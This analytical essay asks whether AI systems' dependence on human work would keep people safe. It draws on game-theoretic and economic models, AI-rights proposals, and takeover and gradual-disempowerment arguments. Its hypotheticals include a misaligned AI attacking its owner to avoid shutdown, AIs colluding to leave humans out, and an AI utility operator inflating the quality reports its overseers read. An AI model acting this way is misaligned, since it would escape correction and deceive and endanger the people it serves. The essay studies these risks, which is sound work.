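Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. They consider an AI that is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals people don't want, and powerful enough to have some chance of winning a fight. Its owner would rather switch it off or retrain it than let it use computing power for its own goals. The AI expects this, so it would rather disable its owner and anyone who would help the owner. Each side can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to stop the other permanently. In each cell of the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

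| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better either way, and the same is true for humans, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given them 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends only on the order of the payoffs, which rests on the assumption that attacking is better than having to defend.

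Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help. In one example, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it and 3,500 to them. Each side then does better than it would by changing course. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the scheme fails, because humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile for the AI. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they would get by ignoring it. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise of good treatment, since humans would gain by breaking it later.

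Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI with the right to make contracts could agree to design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either side could sue if the other cheated. The AI would also need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it. A contract not to go to war would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. A court can enforce small deals, and the two sides can repeat them as long as neither attacks. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 deals each has made 5,001, more than the best attack would have brought.

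Attacking first is then no longer always the better choice. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack than to go on trading. Salib and Goldstein therefore argue that granting rights would also signal that humans intend to cooperate, which would make it safer for the AI to do the same.

The figure of 1,667 ignores discounting, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more deals were needed, but this is true only if the discounting is mild. If each deal counts for a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/d, which is above 5,000 only if d is below 0.06 percent. That allows a discount rate of about 20 percent a year if there is one deal a day, but almost none if there is one deal a year. A risk that trade will end has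 the same effect, so an AI that expected human work to lose its value soon would have little reason to wait. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation also depends on having no fixed last round, since neither side has a reason to hold back once it knows that no more deals are coming.

I think the bigger problem is the 5,000.

That figure has to include everything the winner would go on to make from the loser's resources. In the land example, the AI made 8 a day by taking the land and 4 by renting it, so the gap grew every day and no number of deals would have closed it. The game ends in peace only if trade with people creates more in the long run than their resources would without them, which is the point in dispute.

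Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade is associated with peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have less religious conflict today, and a 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. But both sides in these studies were human, and neither could run the other's economy without the people in it.

The two-player game leaves out deals among AIs. If there are many AIs, they could trade under contracts with each other, and excluding humans would lose them only the gains from trading with humans. Salib and Goldstein think copies of the first such AI might act as one decision-maker, which would make the two-player game realistic. But Hanson's argument assumes many separate AIs that need protection from each other, and that assumption would then be false.

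They accept that rights would not restrain an AI powerful enough to attack while losing almost nothing, and that rights might help a weaker AI become that powerful. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. One would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and another might forbid them to get better at tasks that people still do best. The second duty would keep people useful by stopping AIs from becoming substitutes for them, so it would have to be enforced against everyone who stood to profit from breaking it.

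### Compromise instead of war

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, makes a similar proposal but argues for it differently. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expects AIs that can plan and act independently to emerge soon, and expects some of them to seek autonomy, either by escaping or by asking for it. He contrasts two responses. AI control, an agenda that Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris advocate, tries to stop such AIs from gaining independence. The alternative is to give them legal freedoms, so that they can pursue their goals openly and have less reason to deceive anyone.

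Barnett argues more broadly that even a powerful AI with strange goals has little reason to kill or steal, because it could get rich lawfully. A takeover might fail, and the more allies it needed, the more likely someone would be to expose it. War also destroys things that both sides want, so well-informed rivals can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting.

Salib and Goldstein give an example of such a deal. If a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, war is worth 40 percent to each. Both should prefer any split that gives them more than that. But the terms depend on each side's chance of winning. If the AI had a 99 percent chance and the war would destroy only 1 percent of resources, war would be worth about 98 percent to the AI and 1 percent to humans. A deal would still be possible, but humans would get only between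 1 and 2 percent. That share might be plenty in a much richer world, or it might be too little to pay for food.

A deal also has to last, but an AI that expects to be stronger next year can ask for better terms then, which gives humans a reason to strike first. And the AIs could make a deal among themselves that leaves people out, if human resistance would make a war only slightly more damaging.

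### Goodwill as an input

An AI can't buy everything it needs from people. Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply, and its only objective is to maximize the volume it delivers. It needs permission to operate, which the city council can withdraw. It also needs honest information, such as residents' reports of leaks that the sensors missed, and technicians who are willing to come out at night and fix a pump properly. All of these depend on how people think the system treats them. Goodwill is therefore an input in the sense of the basic model, and treating people badly enough would lower the volume delivered.

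This sets a minimum for how well people believe they are faring, which can differ from how well they are faring. Suppose the council will cancel the contract if the quality of service seems to fall below 30. A system whose only goal is volume will keep quality at 30. If it also writes the reports the council reads, and can make quality look 10 points better than it is, it will keep quality at 20. People are safer if they have their own ways of checking the quality.

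An optimizer may also be able to replace the parts of goodwill one at a time. Better sensors could replace residents' reports. Robots could replace willing technicians, or the system could force people to work. Permission is harder to replace, but the system needs it only from those who can switch it off, so it could please the council while neglecting a poor district that has no influence there. Because trust takes a long time to build, a system has much more reason to maintain it if it expects to need it for decades than if it expects to manage without permission next year.

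### Eight hundred gigawatts

Even if people contributed almost nothing, a very powerful AI might keep them because doing so would take so little of its resources. Hanson expects people's "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable place in a vast, rich universe. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense*, reply that an AI could do many things with negligible resources and would need a reason to do this one. For example, you could easily keep forty-one stones in your house, but you probably don't.

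A person needs about 100 watts to live, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output, a tiny amount for an AI that could harvest stars. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the exchange argument even to this very small gain. They argue that the AI would not spare the power unless it cared about keeping people alive, or about the consequences of doing so, more than about anything else it could do with that power.

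Their figure of 800 gigawatts also covers only the power human bodies use. People live on plants, which need sunlight, and Earth intercepts roughly 200,000 times as much solar power as that. To keep people alive, an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap that moved with Earth and prevent the collectors' waste heat from overheating the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is probably possible but would take effort. They also expect the AI to start out on Earth, where the oceans would be a useful coolant and sparing them would slow it down.

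They compare people to an anthill, which hardly anyone bothers to feed. The comparison is a little unfair because people, unlike ants, can make deals. They can offer to work, or at least to move out of the way. The words "or its consequences" allow for this, and the small effort needed to support people matters here, since even a small benefit from trade, law or goodwill could outweigh it. Hanson's retirees have little to offer except their legal claim to what they own. AIs would have a reason to honor that claim if breaking it made their own property less safe, but not if they could exclude humans from the law and still rely on it among themselves.

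## The case that substitutes will end the need for humans

A telephone network is useless unless something connects the calls. Human operators did this at switchboards until automatic exchanges replaced them. People who expect AI to stop needing humans think machines will take over the jobs humans now do for it in the same way. They can accept that power grids and chip factories are essential to AI without accepting that the people who run them are.

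### Adding a machine that does the same job

In the fixed-proportions example, an optimizer with a budget of 100 needed a quarter of a unit of human upkeep, h, for every machine, k. It stopped cutting at 80 machines and 20 units of upkeep. Now suppose that a replacement technology, m, can do the human job, with one unit of m standing in for one unit of h. Output becomes

min(k, (h + m)/0.25).

The job is still a perfect complement to the machines, but people and m are perfect substitutes in doing it. Economists often model automation in a similar way. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), labor can perform every task, and capital can also perform the automated ones.

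If a unit of m costs more than 1, the optimizer buys none and keeps its 20 units of upkeep. If m costs less than 1, the optimizer sets h to zero. At a price of 0.4, it buys about 90.9 machines and 22.7 units of m, and output rises from 80 to 90.9. At 0.99, output rises only to about 80.2, but upkeep still falls from 20 to zero. Output would still be zero if the job were not done, so the complementarity is as strong as before, but it now protects m instead of humans.

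h could stay above zero if the substitute is scarce or if no machine can do some part of the job. If only 15 units of m are available at 0.4, the optimizer buys them all and keeps about 6.8 units of upkeep. If the human job consists of ten equal tasks and m can do nine of them, the optimizer keeps about 2.2 units of upkeep, all for the tenth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) similarly concludes that, across a whole economy, human labor persists even with unlimited computing power if there is at least one essential physical task that no amount of computing can automate.

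*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds on a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo, who calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of a little more of it, does too. According to the paper, once AI automates every bottleneck in this model, labor and computing power add to output separately instead of multiplying each other, much as h and m do here. Total wages end up at least as high as before, but their share of the economy goes to zero, and Restrepo concludes that "we won't be missed."

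The wage result can't be compared directly with h = 0, though it looks more reassuring, because the two models differ in whether anyone decides to keep the workers alive. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* uses a version in which the supply of each human skill is fixed, so nobody makes that decision. In the other model, the optimizer makes it, because the workers' upkeep comes out of its own budget.

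*Some Simple Economics of AGI* disagrees with Restrepo about the bottleneck. It argues that people will still have to verify what AI agents produce, because otherwise the economy will fill up with work that only looks valuable. But verification is also a task, and an AI with other goals might be able to do it itself. People are well placed to judge whether work serves people, but such an AI would only need to know whether the work served its own goals.

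### What a substitute is worth

Suppose the budget of 100 is for one year. The optimizer spends 20 a year on people, and doing the same job with m at 0.4 would cost 8. Switching is worth at least 12 a year, because the optimizer could keep output at 80 and save the 12, or do better by spending it on more machines. At a discount rate of 5 percent, 12 a year forever is worth 12/0.05 = 240 today. Any development cost below 240 is therefore worth paying, even though 240 is twelve times what the optimizer spends on people in a year.

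The more an optimizer spends on people, the more it gains by replacing them, so its need for people gives it a reason to develop a substitute. If the optimizer needed only 1 unit of upkeep, the same substitute would save 0.6 a year and be worth just 12, which might not justify developing it.

Being needed also gives people leverage, which is another reason to replace them. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that the workers strike and output falls to zero. The optimizer then expects to produce 76 a year instead of 80. A substitute that costs 1.1 a unit, more than the people do, would let it produce about 78.4 every year, so an optimizer that maximizes expected output would switch.

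These numbers assume that the development succeeds and that the optimizer collects the savings forever. At a discount rate of 20 percent, the savings are worth only 60, and if development has a one-in-three chance of success, their expected value falls from 240 to 80. Replacing the whole chip industry might cost far more than the savings would justify. But the optimizer doesn't have to replace everyone at once, and each job it automates saves money that it can spend on automating the next.

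People also supply savings, which pay for investment. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) model when automation could continue without those savings. An economy reaches this point, which they call breakaway, when savings out of the income from machines and AI workers cover the investment that further automation needs. In their model, it can be best for an investor to start relying less on workers' savings while those savings still bring a net benefit, because the investor expects wages to shrink and changing the source of finance takes time and money. An optimizer can therefore begin to do without an input that is still useful.

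### Removing people who are still useful

An optimizer might even get rid of people who were worth their upkeep. In the CES example with equal weights, where machines and upkeep both cost 1, the optimizer spends 50 on each and produces 50, whatever the elasticity of substitution σ. Without people, it could spend all 100 on machines. The last column shows how many more units of resources it would then need to produce 50 again.

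| σ | Output without people | Extra resources needed to reach 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| 2 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 42 | 19 |
| 10 | 46 | 8 |
| 20 | 48 | 4 |

The extra resources would have to be things people hold for themselves, such as land or electricity, because upkeep is already part of the 100. Removing people benefits the AI at σ = 10 if it frees more than about 8 units of these resources, but never at σ = 0.5.

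This calculation differs from the one that sets the floor. With the budget fixed at 100, cutting upkeep from 50 to 49 lowers output at every σ in the table, so an optimizer that tried only small cuts would leave upkeep at 50. Removing people can raise output because it brings in resources that small cuts don't. The optimizer would prefer to take the 8 units and keep the people working if it could, since a budget of 108 yields 54. At σ = 10, useful people are therefore in danger if they hold resources the optimizer wants and can stop it from taking those resources while they're around.

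### The best means to almost nothing

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI much smarter than people would find something better than a human for nearly every job. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they argue that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient way to solve a problem. A human and an AI playing chess as a team beat a human playing alone but lose to an AI playing alone. Doctors who combine their own knowledge with an AI's often make worse diagnoses than the AI alone.

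Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with people who say AI would value humans for their different perspectives. They answer that an AI could design other AI minds, which could be far more diverse than people and take fewer resources to run. They think optimists tend to start from an outcome they like, such as AI keeping people around, and then look for reasons an AI might want it. They think it would be better to start from what the AI wants and ask how it could get more of that with fewer resources. It would keep people only if they were the best way to satisfy one of its preferences, and Yudkowsky and Soares think something else would satisfy almost any preference better.

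"Best" seems too strict a test when the better worker's time is scarce. As the case from trade showed, it can then be worth hiring someone who is worse at everything, because this frees the better worker to do something more valuable. A human partner doesn't free a chess program in this way, so that reason for keeping the human doesn't apply.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky answers the argument from trade by imagining an attempt to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77. Even if Arnault wants a cookie and values it at more than $77, he will buy yours only if he can't get one for less from someone else. In the replacement model, m corresponds to that other seller. If an AI can turn the resources that people live on into workers that cost less than people do, its time won't stay scarce enough to make people worth hiring.

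A commenter on *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people are "far from perfect substitutes for AIs" and can therefore specialize and trade with them. This is a good reason to doubt that σ is infinite, but people are also imperfect substitutes at σ = 10, where 8 units of resources are enough to outweigh everything they add.

### The intelligence curse

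The optimizer could also be a government or a company that uses AI. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that such powerful actors will stop investing in people once AI can do people's jobs. It says they care about ordinary people because those people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten their power. Governments build schools so that citizens will earn more, and technology companies do employees' laundry to keep them from leaving for a competitor.

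Drago and Laine contrast AI with earlier office technology such as the laptop. A laptop made an analyst more productive, but the company still needed the analyst to use it. They imagine an AI system in 2030 that does any junior employee's work faster and better, for $10,000 a year. The company first stops hiring juniors, then lays off increasingly senior staff, and eventually some boards replace the chief executive. Laws, unions and cautious managers could slow this down, but a company that doesn't adopt the system risks losing to one that does.

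Lower pay wouldn't necessarily save the jobs. Drago and Laine cite an argument by Barnett that humans have a "biologically imposed minimum wage", because they have to eat. In the replacement model, people can't compete on price with a machine that costs 0.4 if staying alive costs them 1.

Drago and Laine argue that companies would not need ordinary people as customers, because businesses could sell to one another and to the wealthy, whose plans might include colonizing Mars. They also think it would not help much if parents insisted on human teachers, because a government that gained nothing from an educated population would have no incentive to pay for schools. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rises a lot, governments may be coming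 to depend less on people's work.

The threat of revolt is harder to dismiss, since some autocrats have built welfare states to prevent one. Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would last, because a regime that makes concessions can later return to repression, and AI surveillance and armed drones would make an uprising less of a threat. They don't think the outcome is inevitable, and want to build technology that keeps people economically useful and to strengthen democratic institutions before the incentives change.

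The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, the idea that governments living off oil or minerals neglect their citizens. A commenter on LessWrong, in a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, doubts the standard story and points out that Norway and the Congo, two of its examples, differ in too many other ways. Economists also disagree about the resource curse. Econbrowser's *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?* reports slower growth among resource exporters in a sample of 113 countries, while *Debunking the 'curse of oil'* (2008) reports a finding that resource wealth does not make institutions worse. Daw (2025), in *Natural resources and development*, says the statistical work has not produced a consensus. The incentive Drago and Laine describe doesn't depend on the comparison with oil, but without that comparison there is less evidence that the incentive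 is strong enough to overcome laws and habits.

The same commenter thinks people would face worse dangers than unemployment. In their view, an AI that could do every job could also do the jobs in companies capable of making chemical or biological weapons, and an AI smarter than that might get rid of people altogether. Another commenter expects coups, propaganda and lobbying to do damage before slow economic pressures matter. The series' defenders reply that if a misaligned AI kills everyone in 2027, job losses won't matter, but if it doesn't, the jobs won't come back as AI gets smarter. They add that coups and lobbying get easier once people have lost their economic role.

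That last reply seems right. Someone who seizes power needs soldiers, officials and power-plant workers, or machines that can do their jobs. A coup might come long before full automation, but how much its leader has to worry about what everyone else wants would still depend on which of those jobs machines could do.

### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of the argument. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen these systems function without people.

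In the US economy, about 60 percent of GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and people can afford it mainly because others pay for their work. If AI does most of the work, then by default most of the money will no longer go to workers, and what gets produced will depend less on what they want.

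Culture has a similar limit. An ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. An ideology that AI systems could spread and maintain without human followers could do more damage and survive. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and people who obey most laws without constant force. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this gave even autocracies a reason to educate their citizens. They acknowledge that human institutions have committed terrible crimes, but institutions that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed. In the basic model's terms, there was a floor, though sometimes a very low one.

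This can happen without any AI seeking power. Companies that insist on close human oversight could lose to companies that let AI make decisions faster. If people expect AI to take over a kind of work, employers may stop training workers for it and students may stop learning it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. Human workers then become less useful, which makes automation more attractive even before AI can do the work well.

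Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people get richer but have less and less say over the economy. In the worse one, AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can't afford basic necessities even though the economy as a whole is thriving.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could struggle to stop this even if they noticed it, because the systems they would use to resist are also under pressure. Voters might want the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence politicians and public opinion. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would also have less reason to listen to its voters.

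### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that this argument leaves out ownership. He accepts that people would stop earning wages, but if they own the AI systems and the systems don't earn wages, all the income goes to human owners. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition among them might keep wages low, or governments could tax the wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people.

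Davidson doesn't think everyone would share in this, since only a small fraction of people own much capital. He expects power to concentrate among a few people, and doubts that they would lose it unless AI were misaligned, because there would be only dozens of them, they could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate. He guesses that humanity as a whole losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

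This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it doesn't help people who are safe only because someone needs their work. Owning shares is also a different kind of protection from being needed. A worker who loses their savings can earn more, but someone whose work has no value can't earn back lost shares, so their safety depends on whoever enforces property rights.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit describes a pattern in such objections. Critics who see a problem in one system expect another to fix it, for instance by having the state regulate the economy or culture influence the state. Each suggestion is reasonable by itself, but if all these systems come to rely less on people, each becomes less able to correct problems in the others. This argument is more convincing as a warning than as a prediction, because the connections between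 the systems could also work in people's favor, for example if voters passed strong laws early.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, so that society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks this is historically implausible, because people organize, fight back and change how they use technology. They also act on what they expect to happen. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could likewise cause major social conflict well before AI replaced most workers.

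Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but not to expect it to succeed. Its chances probably depend on when it happens. If power plant workers went on strike today, everyone would have to take notice, including the companies that build AI, but a strike would accomplish little once machines could run the plants.

Davidson also tries to construct the strongest version of the scenario he doubts, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 leading companies and several geopolitical blocs compete. Using slightly misaligned AI gives people an advantage over their rivals, so they come to believe it's fine for AI systems to spend resources on their own projects. Some people want an AI that will tell them what humanity is losing, but most prefer one that plays it down. People could keep control in this version, but fewer and fewer of them want to.

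### A protection with a time limit

If these arguments are right, dependence on people only delays harm, until substitutes are good and cheap enough. Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for AI systems and infrastructure that could keep going if every human died, and forecasts of it are estimates of how long the delay will last. Horses were essential to transport until engines replaced them, and nobody could have predicted from their usefulness alone how long they would be needed.

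Wages may not give much warning either. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by Korinek and Suh's simulations, in which AI takes over all tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks and economic growth makes that work more valuable, but they collapse before automation is complete. Someone looking at pay while wages were rising could easily conclude that people and AI were complements and that workers had little to fear.

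The delay is still valuable if people use it. Workers and voters have the most bargaining power while governments and companies need them, so that is the best time to secure property rights, political rights or part ownership of AI. Those protections would then have to hold once people were no longer needed.

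## The case that being needed does not mean being treated well

Even if substitutes never arrive and AI depends on human work for centuries, people could live badly. Slave owners depended on their slaves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) write in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* that for most of human history, employers got most of their labor through force or the threat of it. They cite an International Labour Organization estimate that more than 12.3 million people were still in forced labor.

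An optimizer's need for human work gives it no reason to look after people whose work it doesn't need. That need also doesn't require it to care about its workers' freedom and welfare, or to protect the natural environment people depend on.

### What the optimizer can leave out

In the fixed-proportions example, the optimizer kept 20 units of upkeep where 50 people had been living. Workers' attachments might lead it to look after more people, because a technician with a hungry child may work badly. But the same attachments give an employer someone to threaten. Acemoglu and Wolitzky list threats against workers' families, guards, and the confiscation of identity documents as tools of coercion.

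An AI that wants a power line repaired needs someone healthy enough to do the work and either willing or frightened enough to try. The repair doesn't depend on whether that person is allowed to quit, move away or vote. Even the comfortable domestication that Butler imagined would leave people with no say in whether they could do these things.

Machines need air, water and farmland much less than people do. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch (2021) imagines software that takes over the work of managers. Companies that automate more outcompete the rest, and eventually a "production web" of firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing can run without input from anyone outside it. Its former workers retire on generous terms. Its goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers are being harmed. By the time people realize that the companies' aims are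 incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies go on to use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people die out.

Critch tells several versions of this story, which differ in whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks keep up. The ending stays the same because competition rewards faster production, no matter who takes each step. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, and argues that fixing or shutting down one company's AI may not stop it. The story needs a reason why the companies' owners, who also need air to live, let it happen. Either their AI systems no longer do what the owners want, or the owners can't agree to slow down together.

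By the end of Critch's story the companies have no use for people, but an AI that still needed some workers might also let the air go bad. Suppose keeping the outside air breathable costs it 15 a year, and keeping one worker in sealed quarters costs 1 a year. Clean air is cheaper as long as the AI needs more than 15 workers, and it also protects people the AI has no use for, because they share the same air. They lose that protection if the AI needs fewer than 15 workers, since sealed quarters are then cheaper.

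### Why an employer might pay more than it has to

The best reply for optimists is that hungry or resentful people do poor work. According to the economic theory of efficiency wages, an employer can gain by paying more than it must, because better-paid workers try harder, quit less often and have more to lose if they are caught slacking. For an AI, the "wage" could be anything it provides, including food, medicine and time off.

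Let e(w) be the effort a worker makes at wage w. Each worker costs w, so a unit of effort costs w/e(w). A raise pays for itself if effort goes up by a larger percentage than the wage. The cost per unit is lowest where its derivative is zero:

(e(w) − w·e′(w)) / e(w)² = 0, which gives w·e′(w)/e(w) = 1.

The left side of the last equation is the elasticity of effort with respect to the wage, which is the percentage by which effort rises when the wage rises by 1 percent. Economists call the equation the Solow condition, after Robert Solow.

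Suppose effort at wage w is e(w) = √(w − 10). Nobody makes any effort for a wage of 10 or less, because people could live that well without the job. The elasticity of effort with respect to the wage is w/(2(w − 10)), which equals 1 at a wage of 20.

| Wage | Effort | Cost per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.41 | 8.49 |
| 15 | 2.24 | 6.71 |
| 20 | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| 30 | 4.47 | 6.71 |
| 40 | 5.48 | 7.30 |

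An employer that pays 12 spends about a third more on each unit of effort than one that pays 20. So a completely selfish optimizer would pay its workers 20, twice what they could get elsewhere, which supports the optimists. But that wage depends only on how effort responds to pay, so the optimizer would still pay 20 if a decent life cost 25.

The condition doesn't include the value of the work either. An AI that needed twice as much work would hire twice as many people at a wage of 20, if enough people were available. Otherwise, it would have to get more out of the workers it had. If the number of workers were fixed and each unit of effort were worth 10 to the AI, it would choose the wage w to maximize 10√(w − 10) − w, which gives w = 35. Scarce workers therefore do well if pay is the only way to motivate them.

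Pay usually isn't the only way to get effort from workers. In Campbell's *A Model of the Determinants of Effort*, effort depends on the worker's own wage, wages at other firms, what the worker thinks is fair, unemployment, unemployment benefits, and how closely the firm monitors people. An employer that could make workers' alternatives worse could get the same effort for less pay. If an AI took over land that people could otherwise live on, so that they could get only 5 without the job instead of 10, the best wage for the AI to pay would fall from 20 to 10.

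### Scarce workers and serfdom

Domar (1969) proposed in *The Causes of Slavery* that scarce labor makes serfdom more likely, which would mean that scarcity does not reliably help workers. Suppose land is free and a peasant can grow 10 units of food on his own farm or on a landlord's. The landlord has to pay him all 10 to keep him, and has nothing left. If the law forbids the peasant to leave and he can survive on 5, the landlord can take the other 5. Domar concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can exist together, but never all three.

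His main example was Russia. From the later fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars and supported its soldiers by giving them land. The land was worth little without peasants, and many peasants were leaving for newly conquered territory in the east and southeast. Great landowners often outbid the soldiers for those who stayed. The government gradually took away the peasants' right to move. Peasants had been free before 1550, but a hundred years later they were serfs. Even in the early nineteenth century, Russian writers measured a landowner's standing by how many male peasants he owned and seldom mentioned how much land he had.

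Domar did not think free land was enough to produce serfdom. The American North had plenty of land but became a region of family farms, because serfdom also requires a government willing to impose it. Klein and Ogilvie, who studied serfdom in Bohemia, conclude that economic fundamentals helped shape it, though politics and other factors could also matter.

Domar's paper also contains an answer to the efficiency-wage argument. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and earns 60, while a slave produces 80 and costs 25 to keep. The owner makes 40 from the free worker and 55 from the slave, even though the free worker is more productive. Freeing the slave would add 20 to output and 35 to the owner's costs. Domar doubted that technological progress would necessarily end slavery, since it can raise free workers' wages as well as their productivity. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, made slavery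 much more profitable.

He thought slavery would end more predictably in a society without technical progress. The population would grow until free workers cost hardly more than slaves, and owning people would no longer be worth the trouble. The slaves would then become free, he wrote, "provided they stay poor."

### Guns and somewhere to run

The Black Death reached England in 1348 and left labor very scarce, but serfdom, which had been in decline, did not come back. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was of little value here. He guessed that the landowners were divided. Those who had lost the most peasants would want peasants free to move, so they could attract new ones, and those who had lost the fewest would want to keep peasants from leaving. The government's attempts to restrict labor looked half-hearted to him, and they failed.

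Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model offers an economic explanation. A worker's effort, a, is the probability that an employer's project succeeds. The employer offers a reward for success and a punishment for failure, and decides how much to spend on coercion, g. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this spending "guns", a term that covers everything from armed guards to friendly courts. A worker who refuses the contract gets her outside option, ū, minus g. More guns make refusing worse for her, so the employer can pay her less.

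Each extra unit of coercion lets the employer cut the reward for success by one unit. If the project succeeds half the time, a cut of 4 saves 2 on average, but if it succeeds nine times out of ten, the same cut saves 3.6. Since more effort makes success more likely, coercion is worth more to an employer who wants more effort, and an employer whose output is more valuable will use more of it. In the model, a coerced worker is therefore worse off with a more productive employer, even though the worker's effort is more valuable there.

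Scarce labor can increase or reduce coercion in this model, depending on which of two effects is larger. It raises the price of what workers produce, which makes coercion more profitable. It also raises wages in the places workers could flee to, which makes coercion less profitable because a worker with a good alternative is more expensive to push to high effort. Such a worker benefits from both the better alternative and the reduced coercion.

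This could explain why coercion declined in western Europe but increased in the east, even though populations fell in both. In the west, the loss of population gave peasants better opportunities elsewhere, particularly in towns. In the east, forced labor increased in what historians call the second serfdom. Western buyers wanted eastern farm products, which made the peasants' work more valuable to their lords, and few towns were strong enough to offer an escape. Acemoglu and Wolitzky present this as a plausible reading and do not measure the two effects. Domar's political explanation could also be true, since a lord can't stop peasants from leaving if his neighbors are eager to take them in.

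### Work that fear does badly

Coercion also works better for some jobs than for others. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes work that mainly requires effort from work that mainly requires care. Supervision and pain can make people carry heavy loads, but ordinary rewards are better at making them careful. In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled workers who cut it from the seam with picks were free.

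Careless or angry workers can also do more damage in some places than in others. Fenoaltea estimates that a slave in the American South worked with about $200 worth of property that needed careful handling, a quarter of the price of an average slave. He estimates that the vines and other improvements one slave tended in a Roman vineyard had cost about five times as much as the slave. A chip factory is more like the vineyard, since an engineer there could ruin equipment worth more than a lifetime's wages.

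The people hardest for AI to replace, such as Heninger's chip engineers with their tacit know-how, may therefore be among the hardest to coerce. How long that lasts depends on why force is bad at producing careful work. Fenoaltea's explanation is psychological: punishment is a poor way to motivate care. If so, watching people more closely won't help much, and constant surveillance might make their work less careful.

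Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest another reason. In their model, workers face more coercion as they become more valuable to their current employer, so they have an incentive to learn skills that are useful elsewhere instead of skills that are useful to that employer. They might even gain by sabotaging the employer's equipment. An AI could catch sabotage on camera, but it would have more trouble noticing that someone had chosen not to learn a skill.

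AI would change much more if the main obstacle were that employers can't tell careful work from careless work. It could watch every worker at once and compare each movement with how the job should be done. If it directed people step by step through an earpiece, it might turn some skilled jobs into simple ones, leaving the workers with less know-how to bargain with.

Better monitoring could also weaken the case for efficiency wages. If the AI can check everyone's work so closely that pay hardly affects effort, we can model this by replacing the square root in the example with (w − 10)^0.1. The best wage then falls from 20 to about 11.1, barely more than people could get without the job.

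Coercion could increase as well. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer pays the reward only when the project succeeds, so each unit of coercion saves a units of pay, where a is the probability of success. The employer adds coercion until one more unit costs as much as it saves. If the employer could observe and dictate effort, each unit would save a full unit of pay. Since a is always below 1, their equations imply more coercion in that case. A better outside option would still help the worker, but it would no longer reduce the coercion she faces. Workers would obey, so none would be punished, and an observer who counted only punishments might think things had improved.

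### Exit, skill and organization

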